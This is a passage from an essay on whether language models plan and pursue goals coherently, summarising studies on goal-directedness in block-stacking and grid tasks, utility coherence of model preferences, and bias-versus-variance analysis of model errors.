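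Krakauer also distinguishes a general factor that only summarises test scores from one that causes them. Psychologists have disagreed for more than a century about which kind the general factor in human intelligence is. Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that tests could correlate because they draw on overlapping samples of many small abilities. Suppose there are 100 unrelated skills and each test uses 50 of them, chosen at random. Two tests will share about 25 skills, which gives a correlation of about 0.5 even though no skill is general. A large set of separate skills could therefore produce a general factor without a simple core.

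Correlations are still useful for forecasting. If developers keep working in the same way, a model that is much better at mathematics will probably be better at planning too. But we can't infer from them what would happen if someone trained a model for mathematics and deliberately left planning out. Exceptions to the pattern are better evidence of whether planning can be separated. DeepSeek-R1 has a large lead over GPT-4.1 in planning despite their similar scores on Epoch AI's index, which suggests that general capability doesn't fully determine how well a model plans.

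### Having an ability and using it

A system might also be able to plan but make little use of this ability. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to measure how far models use what they can do. They defined goal-directedness as

(actual score − random score) / (best score the model's abilities allow − random score).

Suppose stacking two blocks at random gives an average height of 15 cm. If a model builds a 16 cm stack but can measure blocks well enough to reach 17 cm, its goal-directedness is 1/2. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if it does as well as its measurements allow.

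The researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic on tasks with three to five blocks. In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower of two blocks. It could measure each block any number of times, but each measurement had a typical error of 10%. For an 8 cm block that is 0.8 cm, and averaging 16 measurements reduces it to 0.2 cm. To estimate how well a model's abilities would let it perform, the researchers tested its measuring separately, then simulated the full task with errors of the same size.

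Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and went ahead without them. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at building a tower when given the design, but no better than the other models when it also had to choose the design. Encouragement in the instructions helped only somewhat. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their abilities fully, and the models ranked in much the same order on each task.

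So in these models, having an ability was partly separate from using it. But a model may measure only once because of other training, since developers often reward short answers and quick completion. Everitt and colleagues also left out reasoning models, which kept inventing the results of their own actions. Newer models may be much more persistent, since their time horizons are many times longer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's.

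In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B a problem much like the walk to the café. The model was given the whole map of a grid with walls and had to reach a goal square one move at a time. It chose the best move less often on larger grids and on grids with more walls. The researchers point out that failures like these could mean that a model isn't pursuing the goal or that it can't find the way.

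Another of their tests helps to distinguish planning from habit. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. A pure planner would have ignored the key, because it no longer helped in reaching the goal. The model seems to have combined real planning with something like a learned habit of collecting keys. It still reached the goal in 98.9% of the runs without the door, so a system can be good at a task without being a pure planner.

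### Consistent choices and consistent errors

Planning over a long period also requires fairly stable preferences, or later steps may undo earlier ones. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues asked language models to choose between many pairs of outcomes, then looked for a utility function that fitted the answers. More capable models made choices that fitted a utility function better and contained fewer cycles like the taxi passenger's. For comparison, someone who chooses at random between each pair of three outcomes produces a cycle a quarter of the time.

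This supports Yudkowsky's expectation that more capable systems will choose more as though they had a single set of preferences. It is also some evidence against Amodei's view that such coherence is a mistaken assumption, although choosing consistently between two sentences is much less than single-mindedly working towards a goal for weeks. But *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), by Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, found that the values language models express can change considerably with the format of the question. Forced choices can also make a model appear to have a preference when it would otherwise have said it was indifferent.

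*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) examines mistakes instead of preferences. It asks whether a model that fails does so in the same way each time, as one would expect if it were competently pursuing the wrong goal, or in a different way each time. The method divides error into two parts:

average squared error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much the answers differ from one another. If the right answer is 10, a model that always outputs 12 has a mean squared error of 4, all from bias, while a model that outputs 8 half the time and 12 half the time has the same error, all from variance. The paper found that models' errors became less consistent as they reasoned for longer, which is some evidence against the idea that long reasoning makes current models behave like single-minded planners.

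But variance can make up a larger share of a model's error even as the model becomes more accurate and less erratic. If bias² falls from 9 to 1 and variance falls from 3 to 1, the share due to variance rises from 25% to 50%. Inconsistent mistakes also don't show that a system has no stable goal, since a chess player can lose ten games through ten different blunders while trying to win each one.

Inconsistent mistakes are also easier to correct from outside the model. Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly 70% of the time, with independent mistakes. If a program asks it 11 times and takes the majority answer, the result will be right about 92% of the time. If the model instead gives the same wrong answer every time to 30% of questions, asking again doesn't help. Developers might therefore get fairly consistent behaviour from an inconsistent model by wrapping it in a simple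 program, at least on tasks where they can compare its answers. The combined system could then plan reliably even if the model alone doesn't.
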